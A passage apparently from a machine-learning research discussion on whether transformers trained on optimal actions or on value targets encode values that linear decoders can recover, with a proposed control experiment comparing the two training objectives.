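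A transformer can run a value-based algorithm without making values linearly readable. The networks that copy SARSA or Q-learning updates output a weight vector w, and the value of an action is w · φ(s, a). In these experiments the features φ change from task to task, so a linear decoder can't compute this product. It could do so only if the features were fixed, for instance if every task used the same separate feature for each state and action.

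Training on optimal actions constrains values even less. The network turns its action scores into probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to every score. A network whose scores started out as action values could therefore subtract V* from all of them without changing its predictions. Optimal actions on the grid also don't determine γ, as noted earlier, whereas a network trained on values has a particular γ built into its task. For a value-trained network, a decoder's normalised score should peak near that γ. The lack of such a peak in an action-trained network would suggest that the decoder is picking up distance in some general form.

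The cleanest comparison would be to train Fang and Rajan's architecture twice on the same grids and tree mazes, once on optimal actions and once on V*, and to fit the same decoders to both networks. The value-trained network would serve as a positive control. If it output accurate values in the tree maze and the decoder could recover them, the low R² of the action-trained network could not be due to the decoder or the size of the maze. If the value-trained network failed to learn accurate values, three layers might be too few to compute them in that maze, whatever the objective.
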